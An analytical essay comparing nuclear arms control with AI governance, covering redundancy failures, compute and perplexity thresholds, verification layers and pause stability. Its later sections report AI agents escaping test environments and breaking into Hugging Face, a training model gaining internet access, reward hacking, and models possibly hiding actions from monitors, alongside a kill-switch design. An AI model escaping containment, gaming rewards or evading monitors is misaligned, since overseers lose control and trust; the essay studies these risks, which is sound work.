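On 24 November 1961, every line between Strategic Air Command and NORAD failed, cutting the command off from its warning radars. The lines were supposed to follow several independent routes, so an attack seemed a plausible explanation, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. A B-52 near Thule then radioed the base and learned that it had not been attacked. All the routes turned out to run through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

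On 21 January 1968, foam cushions that a crew member had put over a heating vent caught fire aboard the plane. The crew bailed out, and one of them died. The abandoned bomber flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice about 12 kilometres away. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion.

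Commanders had three ways of knowing whether Thule was safe: a direct radio link, the B-52, and a bomb alarm that would show red if it detected a nuclear flash. Because the B-52 carried hydrogen bombs, its crash could have made all three falsely indicate an attack. If one of the bombs had exploded with its full force, the alarm would have turned red and the radio link and the plane would have gone silent, just as they would have in a successful Soviet attack on the base.

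The Defense Department said at the time that the bombs were unarmed and there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation replies that nobody could then guarantee that a detonation of the conventional explosives would not set off a nuclear one. It did not do so in any of the four bombs at Thule, but four is a small sample. Even a nuclear explosion would not have made war inevitable, since other radars would have shown no missiles heading for American cities. But an attack might well have begun by destroying the radar at Thule, and officers would have had little time to interpret the loss of contact. The flight routes that the president had approved did not pass near the base, so the White House might not have thought of an accident.

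Thule is a strong example of a safeguard creating a new danger, but it does not show that backups in general are a mistake. An unarmed plane could have watched the radar just as well. The Air Force used one aircraft both to watch the radar and to carry bombs, which saved a flight but connected the warning system to the bombs. The United States ended its airborne alert the day after the crash, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, although armed bombers stayed ready on runways until 1991.

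### More checks, and more independent ones

Adding another check is the simplest remedy for a single point of failure, but sometimes the added part causes an accident itself. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

In a 2004 article on guards at nuclear plants, Sagan argued that hiring more guards could make a plant less secure. One guard might be working for the attackers, each might leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer might take more risks. Something like the last effect occurred in Europe, where locks on nuclear weapons made commanders more comfortable about spreading them out.

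Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's result depended on his assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, five of them are only about 56% effective together, and six are useless. Bunn instead lowered each guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value for each added guard, which makes five guards about 92% effective together. He also pointed out that a small force may not have enough people to enforce a two-person rule, and that one traitor matters much less among twenty guards than among five.

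Bunn's argument about guards is stronger than Sagan's, because Sagan had shown only that extra people can make things worse, not how often they do. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but its results also depend on the modeller's assumptions. Bunn suggested measuring the effect in the mock attacks that American plants already staged.

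Making checks independent works better than adding more checks of the same kind. Satellites and radars exposed the false alarm of 1979 because they had no connection to the test software that had caused it.

Two independent systems need separate designs, suppliers and trained staff, and somebody has to decide what to do when they disagree. Independent checks on a rival also require access, which is why on-site inspections were much harder to negotiate than satellite monitoring. It can also be hard to know whether checks are independent. Strategic Air Command thought its telephone lines were independent, but a single overheated motor in Colorado disabled them together.

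Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only backups, which they rank among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They would rather remove the hazard or loosen the connections between parts. Ending the airborne alert removed the hazard. Keeping the bombs out of the air would have protected Thule better than any extra equipment on the bombers, but it also made the bombers easier to destroy on the ground.

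### Buying time

Slowing a system down gives backstops time to work. The 1946 plan would have given governments about a year to respond to the seizure of a uranium plant. By the late 1970s, a president might have had only 10 or 12 minutes to judge a warning, according to an interview published by History News Network.

Governments could gain time by storing warheads away from their missiles or by changing the missiles so that they take hours to launch. Sagan argued in *On the Brink* that no reasonable nuclear policy requires keeping more than a thousand weapons ready to fire at once. The main drawback is that weapons that take longer to launch are easier to destroy. In a crisis, both sides might also rush to make their missiles ready again, and each could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

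A president with missile submarines that an enemy can't find does not have to fire before the enemy's warheads land, because the submarines can still retaliate the next day. This removes the need for a fast decision, which a better warning system cannot do. The Cato Institute (2013), a think tank that favours lower military spending, estimated that an American arsenal based entirely on submarines would still deter attacks and would save about $20 billion a year.

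If a country relied on submarines alone, one fault could affect its whole arsenal. For a time, many American submarine warheads would not have worked because of a wire that broke in storage. Land-based missiles and bombers made up for the defect, though hardly anyone knew this. A new way of tracking submarines could also put the whole fleet at risk. Submarines protect weapons from an enemy's first strike, but they are hard to reach by radio. That is why American crews kept the ability to launch by themselves for so long, which meant that any one crew could have started a nuclear war.

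The United States has had missile submarines since 1960 but still keeps the option to launch its land-based missiles on warning. Submarines make it safe for a president to wait, but while the silos remain, an adviser can still say their missiles will be lost in a few minutes. Making it safe to wait seems the strongest of the four remedies, provided the government also gives up the plans that depend on speed.

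### Concentrating control or spreading it

If the aim is to prevent nuclear use, fewer people should be able to order it. Suppose each of nine governments had an independent 0.1% chance of starting a nuclear war in any year. The chance that at least one of them would start a war that year would be about 0.9%. The same reasoning led American presidents to take back the permissions they had given their generals.

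The political scientist Kenneth Waltz objected in 1981 that governments are not independent in this way, because nuclear weapons make their owners afraid to fight each other. Knopf reports that many who share this view favour letting the weapons spread gradually to selected countries. Sagan answered that new nuclear states would have the same kinds of accident as the United States, with less money and experience to prevent them. Waltz's argument is about leaders who understand their situation, so it gives little reason to think the risk of an accident or a false alarm is lower.

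A government may also spread its own weapons out so that an enemy cannot destroy them all. After 2009 press reports about Pakistan's crisis plans, Arms Control Wonk (2009) warned that a second arsenal outside the normal depots could make the country's weapons less secure. Each additional site gives thieves and rebellious officers another place to try to seize a weapon.

Abuse of power is a different problem, because it can happen even when the system works as intended. Someone with sole control of a decisive weapon can use it to dominate others, perhaps without ever firing it, and nobody can stop them. Some generals wanted to use force to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. Truman did not do so, but one president's restraint over four years is weak evidence that a monopoly is safe. To the Soviet government, an international authority under American influence looked much like an American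 monopoly. Rival arsenals limit this kind of abuse but raise the risk of war.

The two aims conflict less if several people must agree before anyone can launch than if each of them can launch alone. Letting each person launch alone makes use more likely, while requiring agreement makes both use and abuse less likely. The same choice arises over whether the head of an AI company should decide alone. Shared control works only if the people who must agree do not depend on each other, but a president can dismiss the officials whose consent some reformers want to require.

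It also lets every participant block action, which is good when deciding whether to fire a weapon but bad when deciding whether to punish a violation. The Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council protected it from abuse by an American-led majority, but also from any penalty for breaking the ban on biological weapons.

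## Verifying limits on AI: what carries over from arms control

A treaty limiting advanced AI would need a chokepoint like fissile material, and most proposals use compute. Verifying compliance would mean finding out how many AI chips a country has and what it does with them.

### Why people compare chips with uranium

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists three properties that make compute attractive to regulators. Outsiders can detect the data centres needed to train a leading model, because they are large and draw a lot of power. Governments can restrict who buys the best chips. Anyone with the records can add up the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic a computer performs.

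Few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, much as nuclear suppliers restrict enrichment equipment.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no real equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. That is a good reason not to build a permanent system on today's supply chain. The nuclear chokepoint also weakened as enrichment plants shrank, but governments still found it worth guarding.

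Chips are harder to trace than fissile material. They are not radioactive and leave no particles for inspectors to swab. Unless someone kept a record, an inspector cannot tell what a chip was computing last month. Infrared cameras can detect the heat of a large data centre, but inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as climate simulation, by heat and power use alone.

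Physics also sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the models the company released that year, including some at the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He credited much of the recent progress to algorithms, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

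The biggest difference is that people can copy a finished model. Nuclear accounting works because a plant has less plutonium after someone takes some, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Governments could therefore keep accounts of chips and training runs but not of the resulting models, so limits on compute have to work mostly before training is finished.

### Between missiles and biology

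Vaynman and Volpe's two variables, distinguishability and integration, help compare AI chips with older technologies. A cluster of thousands of chips is about as easy to find as a missile silo, because it needs a large building, cooling and a lot of power. But outsiders can't see whether the chips are running commercial products, permitted research or military programmes, and the same cluster may run all three.

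Software can help tell these uses apart. Ansari reports that in cooperative data centres, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested how well they do against an operator who is trying to fool them. Even without deception, false alarms would be a burden. Suppose 10 of 1,000 computing jobs were undeclared training runs, and the software misclassified 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of them wrongly.

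AI is also highly integrated into the economy. On both variables it looks more like biotechnology, for which governments agreed to a ban without inspectors, than like missiles. The War on the Rocks essay on AI verification puts chips between the two, which seems right for the largest training runs. Training a leading model still takes a big, expensive installation, while disease organisms can grow in a small laboratory. Inspectors could therefore leave most of the computer industry alone.

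### What to count

In 1972 the superpowers limited missile launchers because satellites could count them, and then put more warheads on each missile. People who want to limit AI must also choose what to measure, and so far lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' figures and cannot independently check them.

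A fixed threshold for training compute goes out of date in two ways. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so more and more models cross the threshold, and better algorithms produce capable models that stay below it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned early on that companies were also getting better results by letting models reason for longer when they answer, which a limit on training does not cover.

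Anthropic accepted 10^26 FLOP as a starting point in a Californian law, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. That is sensible, but it means a treaty would need someone with the authority to keep changing its central threshold.

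OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes measuring a model's perplexity instead of the computing that went into it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

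A lower score is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 started to solve important open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose only from 37% to 47% as the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

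Under the proposal, developers would agree not to pass a given score until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wanted developers to use perplexity alongside other tests. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that the two men set no number or deadline and named nobody to judge compliance.

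Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because a better pretraining algorithm improves the score even if it uses no extra chips. But it misses what happens after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks like writing code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December that a limit based on loss would need to deal with this gap. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index.

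| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Counting a missile with three warheads as one launcher is a similar mistake. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the intended task. The launcher freeze is only a partial precedent for that worry, because the United States had chosen multiple warheads before the freeze and would have built them without it.

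Comparing companies is difficult too. Pachocki concedes that developers use different test texts and training data. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft made a direct comparison by running a model on the same test, with OpenAI's permission, and reported 0.819. But Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. The United States and China would first have to agree on a secret test and who would keep it.

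Kaplan would combine capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, auditors based inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. These measures are closer to what people fear than compute or loss is, but they would be harder to write into a treaty because two governments could argue for years about a test result. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar took six years to settle even though the rule was clear. Training compute probably works best as a trigger for closer testing by inspectors, with a threshold low enough to account for better algorithms.

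### Six ways to check

Mauricio Baker, then a researcher at Stanford, made an early case for optimism in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that preparation could reduce the difficulties of checking AI agreements to levels that governments had managed in nuclear arms control.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe what verification might involve. It divides inspectors' work into checking that declared computing is what its owner claims and checking that nobody is doing large-scale computing without declaring it. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq to treat these as separate questions.

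Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. In principle, each could provide evidence of compliance even if the others failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Hard security problems, including distrust of the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted check the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
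| Sensors | Measurements such as power use show whether the declared work adds up | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Hard for third parties to check |

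How much protection six layers of verification give depends on how independent they are. Suppose each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation. Six independent layers would expose it 88% of the time (1 − 0.7^6). But the three technical layers might share a hardware flaw, and the three human ones might all fail in a country where staff are too frightened to talk. If each group of three succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 51%. The 30% figure is invented, but the example shows why a government should ask what the layers have in common before relying on the number of layers.

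The technical layers are also far from ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most needed for treaties, such as counting operations on the chip itself, are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and rough power measurements are usable now. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, rather than hardware nobody can tamper with. This seems a more realistic goal, and the IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

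Even perfect records of computing would not show whether a model was dangerous. Inspectors could tell the Soviet Union's banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI has no such measurement. Researchers are trying to read a model's workings from its internal numbers, but their methods do not yet give answers that all experts would accept.

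### When better monitoring causes new problems

The War on the Rocks essay argues that solving one verification problem for AI tends to make another worse. It describes a modest hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would warn each other by declaring every training run above a certain size, with no cap on what either could build. Such an agreement could suit both countries if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

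To check the declarations, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. The same information would show a rival how fast the inspected country could expand its computing in an emergency and how its best laboratory works. Releasing less information would protect these secrets but leave more doubt about compliance. AI tools could reduce that doubt by extracting more from the data, but the rival could use the same tools to infer secrets from it, perhaps years later. Domestic opponents of the agreement could then use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

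Cryptography may ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. As an article in Lawfare explains, one side can run an agreed program on its private data and prove that it did so correctly while showing the other side only the result. The covers on New START warheads served a similar purpose. The War on the Rocks essay calls for AI monitoring that meets this standard, with the inspected country able to check what inspectors collected and kept. It is not yet known whether that would work against a hostile government.

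The essay identifies a real circle, but it need not go on forever. Each round of demands could be smaller than the last, and governments have often accepted imperfect checks, as the United States did under New START.

In line with this record, Panda and James McKeon advise AI experts to avoid planning for the worst case, define their terms precisely, and do the technical work before a political opening appears. They also propose an exchange between verification experts. Precise definitions would matter because a treaty would have to settle, for example, whether a company that trains a model, pauses, and then continues with reinforcement learning has done one training run or two.

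### How long a pause could last

Even good monitoring may not be enough if the time to respond keeps shrinking. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research. One is six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, rather than six, because it learns mostly from the leader's advances and has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster the lagging country could catch up by cheating.

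In the model, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if it does. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the average payoff from cheating is 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*), which falls to 2.5, the payoff from complying, when *p* is about 32%. Monitoring therefore has to give at least about a 32% chance of discovery before the cheating country catches up. The less time there is, the more intensive and costly the monitoring must be. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, which is what each gains if both comply instead of racing.

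| Months into the pause | Time a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

After month 18.9, the monitoring needed to sustain the agreement costs more than it is worth, and the agreement no longer holds by itself. If the countries also verify each other's safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would rule it out from the start. A published plan for a pause by the AI Futures Project would need the agreement to last five years.

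The model's exact figures in months mean little, because Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and control, and assumes that a cheating leader would always need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. The model also treats being overtaken for a while as a serious loss, though in the same scenario a leader that failed to respond for the full three years of a planned pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A 32% chance of discovery may be enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but few governments would accept a 68% chance that a cheat goes undetected.

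The mechanism itself is more convincing. Unused capacity shortens the time a country needs to break out of an agreement, as Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium did. A long pause would therefore probably need to limit how many chips each country installs, as well as what it does with them. Ordinary AI services use the same chips, so those limits would be expensive.

### An "IAEA for AI", one function at a time

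Altman and Brockman suggested an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in May 2023, and others have repeated the idea since. Such an agency would cover only part of the problem, because a deal between rivals to limit their most advanced systems would be closer to a missile treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists promoting peaceful nuclear energy among the IAEA's purposes, so an AI version might have to offer its members access to the technology as well as inspect them.

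Of the IAEA's jobs, setting standards is the easiest to copy for AI. AI Frontiers favours building on existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which helps countries agree on common rules for a technology they all use. An AI agency would have to revise its standards much more often than the IAEA does, because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not.

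Accounting might work better for AI in one respect, because inspectors can count chips one by one, as they do solid fuel assemblies. A register could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. A complete register would show who had enough chips to train a large model, but not whether they were training one.

IAEA-style inspection transfers less well to AI because fuel assemblies stay where they are between visits, while a data centre can switch to another job in minutes. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, argues that past inspection systems will not be sufficient for AI and proposes continuous monitoring, with visits when something looks wrong. This is a sensible approach, but continuous monitoring would require the technical devices that are least ready.

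Enforcement is the weakest part of the nuclear system and would be no stronger for AI. The United States and China, which lead in AI, can both veto penalties in the Security Council, so in practice each would have to enforce an agreement against the other by resuming its own development. Some engineers propose chips that stop working without a valid licence. The IAEA has never had this kind of control over reactors. Ansari warns that one such design, which puts one guard processor beside each chip, creates a single point of failure. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

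### Decades against months

The nuclear arms control system took decades to build. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, the first limits on missiles came after 27 years, and the agency gained broader powers to look for undeclared nuclear work after 52 years, in 1997. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI could change substantially during a single negotiation.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. If training compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 2,000-fold in the shorter period and 65,000-fold in the longer one. Growth may well slow before then, but Pachocki thinks AI itself could bring a burst of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. By the time the metered chips were ready, other countries might also be able to make their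 own chips.

Some nuclear agreements came quickly. The superpowers agreed on the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and signed the partial test ban two months later. Fear made leaders willing to agree, but it also helped that both agreements relied on existing technology, such as teleprinters and fallout detectors. If a comparable scare produced an AI agreement next year, governments would have to verify it with what they have now: declarations, power and billing records, interviews, whistleblowers and spies.

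## Where the comparison with AI breaks down: ownership, agency and deterrence

Leaders of the AI industry often compare their work to the development of nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommends a history of the Manhattan Project to employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard. Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who study nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, object to this analogy in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (2026). They accept that both technologies are powerful, hard to control and useful in peace as well as war, but they think the analogy hides important differences and makes nuclear control look more successful than it was.

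### Companies build AI and sell it

Governments designed the first nuclear weapons, and soldiers still guard today's arsenals. AI comes mostly from private companies, which Panda and LaRoche think are moving faster than governments can regulate. When two governments agreed to limit missiles, they were limiting weapons they owned. To limit AI, each would also need laws that make its own companies comply.

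*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons's September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, considers how private ownership affects safety. The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". A warhead can do its job for decades without leaving its silo, so locking it away does not make it less useful. But an AI company earns money when people use its models, and wants as many users as it can get. Gibbons argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they should have the same surety as nuclear weapons, but questions whether this is possible now that they have spread so widely.

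Safety engineering is also less mature for AI than for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers must document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Sandia's engineers could aim for a one-in-a-million limit because they could burn and crush weapon parts and see how they failed. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how likely a model that hasn't been trained yet is to do something dangerous.

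Private ownership does not rule out strict control. Private companies run most American nuclear power plants, under licences from a federal regulator that can close them. In 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. AI companies have no regulator with similar power, but governments could create one without taking over the companies.

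State ownership doesn't guarantee caution either. The US military resisted locks on its own weapons for years, and the largest biological weapons programme in history belonged to a government. In one dispute over AI, the private owner wanted more restrictions than the government did. Gibbons reports that when Anthropic refused to relax its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, it lost a Pentagon contract and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". The courts have called that label unlawful.

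### Who decides to release a model

The head of an AI company can decide to release a model that millions of people will use, some of them for harm. Gibbons compares this with the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike and thinks both give one person too much responsibility. But executives answer mainly to investors, whereas the president is elected and can be impeached by Congress or declared unfit by the vice president and cabinet. Officers can also refuse an illegal order.

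These checks on the president are weaker than they sound, because impeachment takes weeks and a missile launch takes minutes. But slow checks would suit AI quite well. A company that waits another month to release a finished model loses money and perhaps its lead over competitors, but it keeps the model. A country that delays its answer to a nuclear attack might lose its land-based missiles. The case for requiring a second consent is therefore at least as strong for releasing an AI model as for using nuclear weapons first. It is strongest when a company plans to let people download the model, because the company cannot recall their copies. It can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

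Competition between companies with similar models makes it harder for one executive to dominate, but it also gives each company less reason to delay out of caution. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue that competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power, according to InfoCom. But OpenAI says that it paused training its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position, and without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

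Outsiders are starting to get some access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what they are evaluating. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

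OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord that several AI companies signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

Auditors who can only report may not achieve much. Sandia's warnings about old bombs changed little until Congress and the press took an interest. Auditors whom the company chooses and pays may have less freedom than Sandia's engineers did. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. In June, Amodei had already called for the government to be able to stop companies from deploying risky models.

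Courts can also act against AI companies when regulators do not. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. By contrast, a court could do little about a president's nuclear order in the minutes before launch. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, so they are poor protection against a disaster that leaves no one able to sue.

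### When the system can act

A warhead does nothing unless someone launches it or has an accident with it. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. It can take steps its user did not ask for or expect.

Panda and LaRoche mention reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models repeatedly got out of their test environments in 2026 and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In the best-known case, the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test how dangerous they could be in a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. They broke in while trying to complete a task people had given them.

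"Human control" therefore has to mean more for AI than for nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi promised to keep humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which makes sense because a missile crew will carry out that decision predictably. At Hugging Face, humans chose the task and approved the test, but they did not choose the break-in. To control an AI agent, people also have to limit what it can reach, notice when it does something unexpected and be able to stop it. They also need some reason to believe that it behaves the same way when nobody is watching.

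Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to talk of AI systems having wishes of their own, and finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. But it agrees that such agents are dangerous, because software can do terrible damage without being conscious or even autonomous. This seems right, since the bombs at Goldsboro were also dangerous without having any volition.

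But an agent, unlike a fire or other accident, can try a different approach when one fails. The designers of nuclear weapons could protect the firing circuit with a pattern of 24 pulses because a burning wire was very unlikely to produce it. An agent trained to finish its tasks may keep trying until something works, and a company may run thousands of copies at once. If a barrier stops 99.9% of attempts, it will probably hold against a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). If an approach works once, other copies may be able to use it too.

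Altman and Brockman worry about a more distant problem. They argue that people could lose control of even a system that fully shares its developers' intentions if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. The incidents of 2026 are not evidence for this, because people could work out afterwards what the agents had done. But a similar problem already exists in nuclear command, where a president may have to act on a warning he cannot check.

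### A switch for the whole laboratory

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited access to the internet. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the company's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The job was supposed to stop automatically but kept running, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

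OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what the company changed after the Hugging Face break-in showed that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone. According to IT之家's summary, OpenAI no longer connects the training environments for its frontier models to the live internet, and has added several layers of isolation around them. It now uses safety cases throughout training, although it expects them to slow down releases. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model, they can give it access to the internet, internal messages and code, so the company then depends more on monitoring and on the model's own behaviour.

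OpenAI also built a central system for stopping jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If Control Room cancels the number, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. A job therefore cannot keep running just because its own code ignores an order to stop.

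If Control Room breaks down, every research job stops too. Weak links in nuclear weapons work the same way, since their failure disables the weapon. But a nuclear command system as a whole could not work like this, because an enemy could then disarm the country by bombing its headquarters. Perimeter was designed in almost the opposite way, so that losing contact with Moscow moved it closer to launching. The always/never problem is milder for AI research. Stopping a job by mistake wastes money but does not invite an attack, so AI companies have much less justification than generals for choosing "always".

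Control Room's speed matters only once somebody has decided to stop a job. It should fix the failure of the automatic stop in September, but not the confusion over whether stopping was right. The 35 seconds also exclude the time monitors need to notice a problem, and a model that hid its actions from them might never set off an alert. NDTV points out that the system does not prevent a model from attempting something risky. It also cannot stop a copy already running on someone else's computers.

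### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a way to apply deterrence to AI with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their argument has four steps:

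1. A country that built superintelligence first might use it to dominate every other country, or might lose control of it and endanger them all.
2. Rivals could not safely accept either outcome, so they would want to stop the project before it succeeded.
3. They would have the means to do so. Spies could tamper with a training run, hackers could attack a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort a missile could destroy the building.
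4. Because each country would expect its own project to be sabotaged, none would gain by making a dash for superintelligence.

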